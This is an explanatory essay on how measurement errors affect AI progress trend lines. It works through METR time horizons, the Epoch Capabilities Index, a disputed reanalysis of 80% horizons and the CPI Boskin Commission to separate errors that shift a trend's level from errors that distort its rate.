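# Measurement errors in AI progress trends: which distort the rate and which only shift the level

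## How AI progress is turned into a trend line

To draw a trend line of AI progress, a researcher scores the capability of models released over several years, plots the scores against the release dates and fits a line. The slope of that line is the measured rate of progress, and forecasters use it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of capability. Every score has some error. An error of the same size at every date moves the whole line up or down, while one that grows or shrinks over the years changes the slope. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the scores were produced.

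### Benchmark scores and saturation

Most trend lines in AI progress start as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Percentages work well for comparing two models released in the same month, but badly for tracking progress over five years, because they can't go below 0 or above 100.

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, a test can tell models apart only in the middle of its range, because models of very different ability can all score 0% if it is too hard for them or 100% if it is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's far later models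 o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an old and easy test. The usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%, since blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and its plotted line goes flat. This ceiling effect comes from the test, but it looks like a slowdown in AI. Saturation now comes within years of a test's release, sometimes within months. Researchers then write a harder test, but 30% on the new test and 95% on the old one aren't on the same scale, so the line can't simply continue. Some new tests are also designed so that scores start near the floor. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, filtered out questions that the best models of the day could answer.

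Current work mostly uses two methods to get around the ceiling on percentage scores. One measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no upper limit. The other keeps the percentages and uses statistics to combine many tests into one scale with a wider range.

### The time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, took the first route. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of several files is a shell script, take a person a second or two, and the longest take around 30 hours.

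METR first measures how long tasks take skilled professionals. It recorded more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and for most tasks used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (A geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, so 30 minutes and two hours average to one hour.) For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length instead. The measured length depends a good deal on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

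Then the models attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, with tools for running code. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at every task length:

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The task's length is t, and the fit estimates β, how sharply success falls off with length, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the "50% point", the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

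Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β close to 1 (with natural logarithms), which makes the odds of success h divided by t. The odds are therefore about four to one on a 15-minute task and about one to four, a 20% chance, on a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model also does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

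In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line by ordinary least squares. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

### Why a straight line means a constant doubling time

On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so the step from two seconds to four seconds is as tall as the step from two hours to four. A line that climbs by the same height every month therefore describes a quantity that grows by the same factor every month, and such a quantity always takes equally long to double. In symbols, if H₀ is the horizon on some starting date, T the doubling time and d the time elapsed, then

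H = H₀ × 2^(d/T), and so log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + d/T

The second equation is a straight line. Its slope, 1/T, is the number of doublings per unit of time. Its intercept, log₂ H₀, is the line's height on the starting date. A doubling time of 212 days means 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 3.3.

A trend line's level can change a lot while its slope barely changes. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes METR's time horizons roughly five times shorter, but the doubling time only goes from 212 days to 213. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found something similar when accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation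 of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. They reasoned that if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together.

But that reassurance applies only to errors that all the models share. The slope also depends on which models are included in the fit. Fitting only 2024 models shortened the doubling time to 104 days, though the speed-up was hard to distinguish from noise at the time. METR's enlarged task suite of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

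An exponential, which is a straight line on a log scale, fitted METR's horizon data to March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve that levels off would be hard to fit, because its first half looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted plateau.

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the task suite used to measure it does. METR warns on its method page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, because a model that completes nearly all of them leaves few failures to fit the curve to. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in the full title of the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

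### The capability index

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, took the other route. They assumed that each model has one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, both on the same scale, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Each test has its own slope, separate from the slope of the trend line, which sets how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases. On an imaginary test with difficulty 2 and slope 2, using capability estimates from Ho and colleagues, Claude 2.0 (1.40) would score 23%, GPT-4.5 (2.09) would score 54%, and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 79%. With a slope of 6, they would score 3%, 63% and 98%. A steeper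 test separates models more sharply when their capabilities are close to its difficulty, but it barely separates models that are all well above or all well below it.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores, using only the 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get comparable capability estimates if other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. The zero and unit were therefore set by fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

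The index is calculated without dates, but the capabilities of the leading models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The trend can be plotted without taking a logarithm because the index already behaves like one. Ho and colleagues compared the index with METR's results and found that it tracked the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85), with one unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about 40 times longer. By that conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the instrument and period chosen.

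The public version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, uses the same approach with larger numbers. In Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An Epoch AI analysis of September 2026 put the usual gain since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so five points is a little over four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

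GPT-6 Astra's index value is 169 in the November newsletter but 166 in an earlier Epoch AI note, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). Values from different fits of the statistical model behind the index are hard to compare, and anyone who takes one point of a trend from an old publication and the next from a new one may plot a change in the scale as progress. A single overall value also hides differences between domains. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. A high index value also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two index leaders.

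### What else goes into a score

Both methods inherit whatever affects the underlying scores, and model ability is only part of that.

Contamination happens when a model is trained on test questions, their answers or close variants of them. This can raise its score without a matching gain in ability, which is why METR keeps most of its tasks private.

Elicitation is the work and resources an evaluator puts into getting a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. METR does this work on a separate set of practice tasks before it runs the real ones.

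The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task. Kwa and colleagues used a slightly different harness for o1 and o1-preview, which seemed to use tools poorly in the standard one.

The task mix is the kinds and difficulties of the tasks an evaluator uses to measure performance, and the share of each. METR (2026) found its own trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

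### Why the rate matters

Forecasters want a date, and the rate supplies most of it. If the horizon now is H and the threshold of interest is H*, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go:

wait = T × log₂(H*/H)

Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one working month, or 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes. If each doubling takes 212 days, models would reach the threshold 4.3 years after early 2025, in the middle of 2029, which is within the paper's range of late 2028 to early 2031. If each takes 131 days, they would reach it after 2.7 years, in late 2027.

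In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR, describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra guessed 24, in case recent progress was faster than that trend. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which meant that more than half of the year's expected doublings had happened in under two months. The estimate was too uncertain to show how fast the trend was, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra still concluded that the January forecast had been much too conservative.

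In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published a forecast that relies even more heavily on the rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Only months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given even odds of it before 2029. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

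## Errors in the level and errors in the rate

A recorded score mixes a model's capability with two kinds of error. Write t for the release date, c(t) for true capability on the scale of the trend, and y(t) for the score:

y(t) = c(t) + b(t) + e(t)

The bias b(t) is the systematic part of the error, which would recur if the evaluator measured the same model again in the same way. The noise e(t) varies between measurements and averages out to zero. A bias that is the same size at every date is a level error, while one whose size changes with the date is a trend error.

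Time horizons use a logarithmic scale, so one unit of c(t) can stand for one doubling. If horizons are ten times too long at every date, they are always 3.3 units too high. This is a level error when measured in doublings, but the gap in hours keeps widening, so the classification depends on the unit. If the task suite happens to be easy, the resulting error belongs in b(t), not e(t), because all the models share it.

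### How bias gets into the slope

Ordinary least squares calculates the slope of a trend line as cov(y, t)/var(t). The variance of the dates measures how widely they spread, and the covariance measures how far scores and dates rise together. If true capability grows at a steady rate g, then

measured slope = g + cov(b, t)/var(t) + cov(e, t)/var(t)

The last term is zero on average. The middle term is the systematic error in the slope, and it depends only on how the bias changes with the date. A constant bias of any size adds nothing to the slope error, because its covariance with the date is zero.

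A measurement error that grows steadily, b = kt, adds exactly k to the measured slope. Collecting ten years of data instead of two doesn't reduce this, because the error adds k to the slope over any period.

A bias that curves upward, b = qt², creates a false acceleration. With evenly spaced models, it adds 2qm to the fitted slope, where m is the midpoint of the window, so progress looks faster in later windows. Suppose true capability doubles every 8 months throughout, or 1.5 times a year, and q is 0.05, with t in years from the start of the data. A fit to the first three years gives 1.65 doublings a year, a doubling time of 7.3 months. A fit to the next three gives 1.95 doublings a year, a doubling time of 6.2 months.

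The last shape is a single step, such as a one-off change of procedure that lifts every later score by D. Let the models spread evenly over a window of length T, with the step after a fraction f of it. A share 1 − f of the models come after the step, and their average date is fT/2 later than the average for the whole window, so the covariance is f(1 − f)DT/2. The variance of dates spread evenly over T is T²/12. Dividing one by the other gives

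error in the slope = 6f(1 − f)D/T

Because T is in the denominator, the same step can be harmless or serious. Suppose the true doubling time is 7 months, and a change of procedure six months ago doubled all later measured horizons. In a six-year window ending today, the step adds 0.08 doublings a year to the estimated rate, which gives a doubling time of 6.7 months. In a window covering only the last year, it adds 1.5 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. A window that opens after the change contains no step, so the error affects only the level.

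Noise also distorts the slope more in short windows, but the error can go in either direction. With twelve evenly spread models, the standard error of the slope is roughly the typical random error of one score divided by the window length T. If that random error is one doubling, the slope is uncertain by about 0.17 doublings a year over a six-year window and by about one doubling a year over a one-year window. Adding more models reduces this uncertainty but not bias.

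### From errors to dates

A forecaster who knows the doubling time can convert a level error into months. If the measured horizon is too long by a factor of k, the model needs log₂(k) more doublings than forecast to reach a given threshold, and the date slips by that number times the doubling time. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at 7 months each. Kwa and colleagues gave the same figure, "around 2 years", when they argued that their forecasts could hold despite large measurement errors. The delay is the same for every threshold, but it is shorter when progress is faster. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold error adds 14 months.

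Level errors can still be large. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so even if both horizons doubled every 7 months, a forecast for computer use based on the software trend would be three to four years too early.

An error in the rate shifts distant forecast dates more than near ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

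A modest drift in measurement bias is enough to matter, though few evaluators would get the doubling time wrong by a factor of two. If a bias starts at zero and grows steadily until measured horizons are twice their true length after three years, it adds a third of a doubling a year to the measured trend. A measured doubling time of 7 months is 1.71 doublings a year, so the true rate is 1.38, or a doubling time of 8.7 months. Each remaining doubling therefore takes 1.7 months longer than forecast. The latest measured horizon is also twice the true one, so reaching any given horizon takes one more doubling than forecast.

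| Doublings to the threshold, as measured | Forecast wait | Delay if all horizons are ten times too long | Delay if the bias grew twofold over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 28 months | 23 months | 15 months |
| 8 | 56 months | 23 months | 22 months |
| 16 | 112 months | 23 months | 36 months |

For near thresholds the tenfold level error is worse. Past about nine doublings the twofold drift overtakes it, and the gap keeps growing.

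If a bias keeps growing at the same pace, future scores will match the extrapolated trend, but the capability they are meant to measure will arrive later than forecast. A forecaster's success at predicting scores is therefore weak evidence against a trend error.

### What the METR paper was trying to estimate

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, defended it on roughly these grounds in a note for METR nine months after it came out. Kwa thought many readers overstated the precision of individual horizons. The most important numbers, in Kwa's view, were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it would reach one working month, and estimating them didn't require an exact horizon for any one model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and Kwa had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours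 or 6.5. For GPT-2, at the low end of the chart, it made little difference whether the horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The algebra mostly supports this. In an imaginary fit of twelve models evenly spaced over six years, lengthening the first horizon sixfold would raise a 7-month doubling time to about 7.8 months, which is within the paper's margin of error. If the same twelve models spanned only one year, that mistake would raise it from 7 months to 19. The defence therefore holds for the long-run trend but not for the short trends that people have since fitted to the latest models.

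Kwa made a similar point about errors in the human completion times used to measure task length. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so even an error that grows with task length can't change the doubling time much. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated twofold relative to the shortest, about one of those 13 doublings would be spurious.

But the latest models cover only a small part of that range. Kwa passed on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the measured horizon rose by 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. If the tasks around the later model's horizon take half as long as METR assumed, and the times for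 shorter tasks are right, the true rise was 1.3 doublings, or one every 7 months, which matches the old long-run rate.

The error could equally make the measured rate too low. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful human attempts, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. They expected this bias to be greatest for long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time, and concluded that they might be underestimating the pace of improvement. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. If this affected only the level, it would shift the trend by only three or four months at a 7-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which can't be tested with the public data. Long tasks would then look too short, newer models' horizons would come out too low, and the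 true slope would be steeper than the measured one.

For one benchmark there is direct evidence of a trend error of this kind. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had estimated how long a fix would take. The annotators assumed an engineer who already had a few hours' familiarity with the code. METR timed its own contractors, who had none, on six of the issues:

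- Four came from the category of fixes under 15 minutes, which the analysis counted as 3.9 minutes each. They took 33 minutes on average.
- Two came from the category of one to four hours, which it counted as 120 minutes each. They took 132 minutes on average.

By the contractors' standard, the annotated times were therefore more than eight times too short for the short tasks and about right for the long ones. Early models had horizons among the short tasks and later models had horizons among the longer ones, so the error shrank as the models improved. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon 7.8 times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but for o1 the ratio was only 0.8. The doubling time for 2024 was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 104 days on METR's own tasks. Six timings are too few to show how much of that difference the annotations explain. The error in each task's annotation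 stayed the same for every model, but the errors still distorted the trend because the models' horizons moved from short tasks to longer ones.

### A disputed error in the 80% horizon

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It fits METR's results with a Bayesian version of the statistics used in educational testing. According to its summary, the error moves forecasts by no more than about a year, "as it's just a level-shift".

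The argument depends on whether 80% success means an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length or an average of 80% over all tasks of that length. The two differ because some tasks are much harder for AI than others that take people equally long. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, and half of all one-hour tasks are easier by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2. Its chance is 97% on the easy tasks and 35% on the hard ones, for an average of only 66%. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. The two meanings agree at 50%, where the same spread gives chances of 88% and 12%, which average to 50%.

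In the reanalysis, a task one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. This gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes under the "typical" definition and 0.8 minutes under the "marginal" definition, which averages over all tasks. METR had published 15 minutes. The marginal definition is the better guide for anyone giving a model an unfamiliar task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), another statistical study of METR's data, uses the same definition.

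The author's tables give the dates on which 80% horizons would reach one month and 125 years under each definition. The marginal dates are later by these amounts:

| Assumed growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 20 months | 20 months |
| Quadratic (speeding up) | 11 months | 10 months |
| Power law (speeding up) | 14 months | 12 months |

The summary's "about a year" therefore holds only if growth is speeding up, and the data aren't enough to tell whether it is. With a constant doubling time, the delay is 20 months, which the body of the reanalysis gives as 1.7 years. Dividing 21.1 by 0.8 gives a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at the fitted 4.3 months each. This delay is the same at both thresholds, as it should be for a level error. When growth speeds up, the line is steeper by the time it reaches the threshold, so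 it closes the same gap sooner.

METR staff replied below the post and disputed the size of the error. One explained that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because its curve is fitted to every attempt at tasks of each length, easy or hard. METR never calculates a typical difficulty. For the newest model then in the data, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes by the typical definition, 42 minutes by METR's method and 5 minutes by the marginal definition. The author conceded that calling METR's figure typical was wrong, but maintained that it wasn't marginal either.

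A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also with the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose length METR had only estimated. These estimates are rough. The statistician recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimate and a measured human time, only about 60% of the estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treats these estimation errors as real variation in difficulty, which widens the spread and lowers the marginal horizon. The statistician's model calculated horizons only from tasks with measured times.

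Two careful analysts used the same definition and largely the same data, but their estimates of the level differ by more than a factor of ten. The replies don't dispute the slope, and the reanalysis gives a doubling time close to METR's.

The error may affect the rate as well as the level. The reanalysis uses a single figure for the spread of difficulty at all task lengths, which makes the gap between the two definitions the same for every model by assumption. If the spread is wider among long tasks, the gap grows as models improve, and the 80% trend is flatter than it looks. A wider spread is quite possible, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had real human timings. Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with task length in their own model. The gap between METR's published figures and the marginal ones may also vary between models. It was a factor of about 19 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet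 and about 8 for the newer model, though these figures are rough and may come from different versions of the task suite.

### A constant error in a growth rate

In the 1990s, economists argued about this kind of error in the Consumer Price Index, the main US measure of inflation. The Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, known as the Boskin Commission, to study the index. In *The CPI Commission*, a summary of the findings, Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1997) estimated that the index overstated the yearly rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. If measured inflation was 3%, true inflation was about 2%.

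The error of 1.1 points a year in the inflation rate is constant, but it compounds in the price level, leaving the index about 14% too high after 12 years and 31% too high after 25. Economists divide wages by the index to see what they can buy, so the error hid a good deal of wage growth. The commission estimated that average real earnings had risen over the previous quarter-century, while the official figures showed a fall. Calling a measurement error constant is therefore ambiguous unless one says whether it is constant in the level or in the rate. For example, if the error in the horizon's growth rate is constant, the error in the horizon itself grows over time.

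The commission attributed part of the drift to a stream of one-off errors. A video recorder might cost $200 in a local shop and $160 in a discount store. Price collectors compared prices only within the same shop, so they missed the saving when a customer switched to the discount store. One switch would have added a small error once, but customers kept switching, and the missed savings added up to 0.1 points a year. New and improved products caused a larger error, 0.6 points a year. Video recorders, microwave ovens and personal computers entered the index a decade or more after they had become common, when their prices had fallen by 80% or more. Repeated small changes in procedure can make a series of AI scores drift in the same way, even if each change would be harmless alone.

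Stopping a drift doesn't remove the error it has already added. Boskin, Dulberger and colleagues (1998), in *Consumer Prices, the Consumer Price Index, and the Cost of Living*, mention a flaw in one formula that added about 0.2 percentage points a year to measured inflation until the government's statisticians corrected it in 1996. The statisticians never revise published values of the index, so the accumulated excess remained as an error in the level. On a chart that spans 1996, the correction looks like a slowdown in inflation.

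The error in the rate can change over time. In *The Boskin Commission Report*, a retrospective by one of the members, Gordon (2006) revised the bias for 1995–96 up to 1.2 or 1.3 points and estimated that improvements to the index had since cut it to about 0.8, though he thought it was still at least 1.0 if the full value of new products and longer lives was counted. The cut to 0.8 would have lowered measured inflation by almost half a point even if true inflation had stayed the same. This is the curved bias again, in the opposite direction. A changing drift distorts comparisons of the rate between two periods as well as the rate itself, whereas a steady drift distorts only the rate.

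### Random errors

Random error is usually less harmful to a trend line than bias, provided it is what econometricians call classical. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) defines classical error as error unrelated to the true value of the quantity, to the true values of the other variables and to the errors in measuring those variables. Classical error in the scores makes the estimated slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

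Real errors often don't fit that definition. Bound, Brown and colleagues compared people's reports of their own earnings with records, including Social Security records, and found that the errors were negatively related to true earnings. High earners tended to report too little relative to low earners, which makes earnings differences look smaller than they are.

This kind of error is serious for AI trends because capability rises over time, so any error that depends on capability also depends on the date. If a test understates each gain in capability by 10%, the measured slope is 10% too low, and a true doubling time of 7 months comes out as 7.8 months. This happens even if the test stays the same over the years.

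Errors in yes-or-no results are another exception. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* shows that the usual statistical models of such results, including the logistic curve that METR uses, give wrong estimates when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, however much data there is. Suppose one result in twenty, chosen at random, is recorded as its opposite. An AI model that really succeeds 83% of the time then appears to succeed 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds of success are roughly the horizon divided by the task length, so the task length at which it appears to succeed 80% of the time would be a fifth too short. The 50% point would not move, because as many successes as failures are misrecorded there.

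### Errors in the dates

Random error on the horizontal axis is different again, because it flattens the slope even when it is classical. Misdating models spreads the points out sideways while their heights stay the same, so the line through them is less steep. The measured slope keeps only this share of its true size:

var(true dates) / (var(true dates) + var(date errors))

Random errors in the dates flatten the fitted slope, an effect econometricians call attenuation. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 months, and so a variance of 4. If the true dates are spread evenly over 12 months, their variance is 12. The fitted slope is then 12/(12 + 4), or 75%, of the true slope, and a doubling time of 7 months appears as 9.3 months. If the true dates are spread evenly over six years, their variance is 432 and the fitted slope is 99% of the true slope.

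Dates can easily be wrong by a couple of months. Kwa and colleagues used the day on which a company first announced a model, but the company may have had the capability for some time before that. They also couldn't test the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If companies always released models six months after finishing them, the trend line would sit six months too far to the right, but its slope would be correct. If the delay shrank from twelve months to six over a six-year chart, the models would span six and a half years of development, and the measured rate would be 8% too high.

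Attenuation also affects each model's success curve, which plots success against task length. Noise in the task lengths makes success seem to fall more gradually than it does. If this noise cuts the steepness β from 1 to 0.75, the 50% horizon can stay the same while the 80% horizon drops from a quarter of the 50% horizon to less than a sixth. A METR staff member said in the discussion of the reanalysis that better human timings would make the curves steeper and lengthen the 80% horizons.

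Some errors in task length don't flatten the curve. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* examines the case where people who don't know a value report their best guess. Good guesses stay closer to the average than the true values do, so the error is related to the true value but not to the guess. When such guesses are on the horizontal axis of a straight-line fit, the slope is still right on average. METR's data probably contain both kinds of error. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 task lengths in the enlarged suite are values given by an expert, and the rest are averages of a few timed attempts.

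## How the choice of unit changes the answer

An error can be the same size at every date in one unit and grow or shrink in another, so the same mistake may be a level error on one chart and a trend error on the next. Suppose a marking scheme gives every model 5 points too many. Over four years the best models' true scores rise from 50% to 90%, while their recorded scores rise from 55% to 95%. What the bonus does to the measured rate depends on the vertical axis:

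| Unit | True gain | Recorded gain | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 | 40 | none |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 2.74 | 25% too high |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.59 | 0.55 | 7% too low |

Log-odds enlarge differences near 100%, so a 5-point bonus equals 0.20 units at the start and 0.75 at the end. Logarithms of the score enlarge differences near zero instead, so the same bonus shrinks over time.

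Converting a score p to another unit multiplies a small error by the slope of the conversion at p. For log-odds, that slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a score of 50% and about 11 at 90%. An error that is the same size at every score stays that way only if the conversion is a straight line, as from percentages to fractions.

An error that is constant in log-odds can also distort the gain in percentage points. A hint that makes every question slightly easier might add 0.4 to every model's log-odds. This raises the score of a model at 50% by 10 points and that of a model at 90% by 3 points, so the measured gain between them is 33 points instead of 40. An evaluator therefore has to know how an error arises before classifying it as a rate or level error.

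An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor is a pure level error only on a logarithmic scale, but an error that adds the same number of minutes to every horizon distorts the growth rate on that scale. For example, if the recorded human times always included ten minutes of reading instructions, a true horizon of one minute would appear as 11 minutes, and one of five hours as five hours and ten minutes. The measured horizon would double only 4.8 times while the true horizon doubled 8.2 times, so a true doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 12 months.

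Moving from a 50% to an 80% horizon is a conversion too. A note by METR (2026) on modelling assumptions gives the formula:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

With β at 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR estimates β separately for each model, so this ratio can differ between models. If β rose from 0.6 to 0.8 over six years, the 80% horizon would go through 0.8 more doublings than the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon doubled every 7 months, the 80% horizon would then double every 6.5 months. The two horizons had nearly identical doubling times in METR's original study, which suggests that β had no such trend up to 2025.

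### Linking MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The same question arises when a harder test replaces an old one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a successor with different questions, more answer options and more reasoning. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, took six AI systems with scores on both and fitted a straight line:

new score = α + β × old score

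(This β is the slope of the link between the tests and has nothing to do with METR's.)

A slope of one means that switching tests only shifts the scores. Every model loses the same amount on the new test, so the gaps between models stay the same. An analyst can add that amount back and continue the old trend line. With a slope of 1.3, every gain looks 30% larger after the switch, and adding a constant can't correct that.

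Costa fitted the line in four units. One of them, the probit, is similar to log-odds but uses the normal distribution. The right-hand column gives the slopes for a hypothetical pair of models that score 80% and 90% on the old test and each lose one unit of log-odds on the new one.

| Unit | Costa's slope | Imaginary pure shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 | 1 |
| Probit | 1.043 | 1.12 |
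| Raw points | 1.312 | 1.73 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 | 2.16 |

The imaginary models drop to 60% and 77%, so the gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 17. The only change is a uniform shift in log-odds, but someone plotting percentages would conclude that the new test exaggerates progress. Costa's slopes rise in the same order. For these six systems, switching tests looks like a level error in log-odds or probits and a trend error in percentage points or logarithms.

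Six systems are too few to support more than a tentative conclusion. The 95% interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so gains on the new test could be from a fifth smaller to a sixth larger than on the old one. According to Costa, a sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from one only if the difference is about 25%. For a difference as small as the one observed, the chance is 6%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 systems with the same noise and spread of scores, though a sample chosen to cover the old test's whole range could change that number.

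The fit also treats the old scores as exact. Random error in them flattens the slope, just as random error in release dates flattens a trend line. And since MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in content as well as difficulty, Costa presents the comparison as a stress test of the method and doesn't recommend any of the four slopes as a conversion. (Costa's other link, between METR's two task suites, departs from one even in logarithms.)

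### Same ranking, different distances

A common way to check a capability scale is to see whether it ranks models in the same order as another scale. That is weak evidence about rates. Imagine three scales on which the best model of each year scores

- 0, 1, 2, 3, 4
- 0, 1, 3, 6, 10
- 0, 4, 7, 9, 10

All three rank the models identically, but progress is steady on one, accelerating on another and slowing down on the last.

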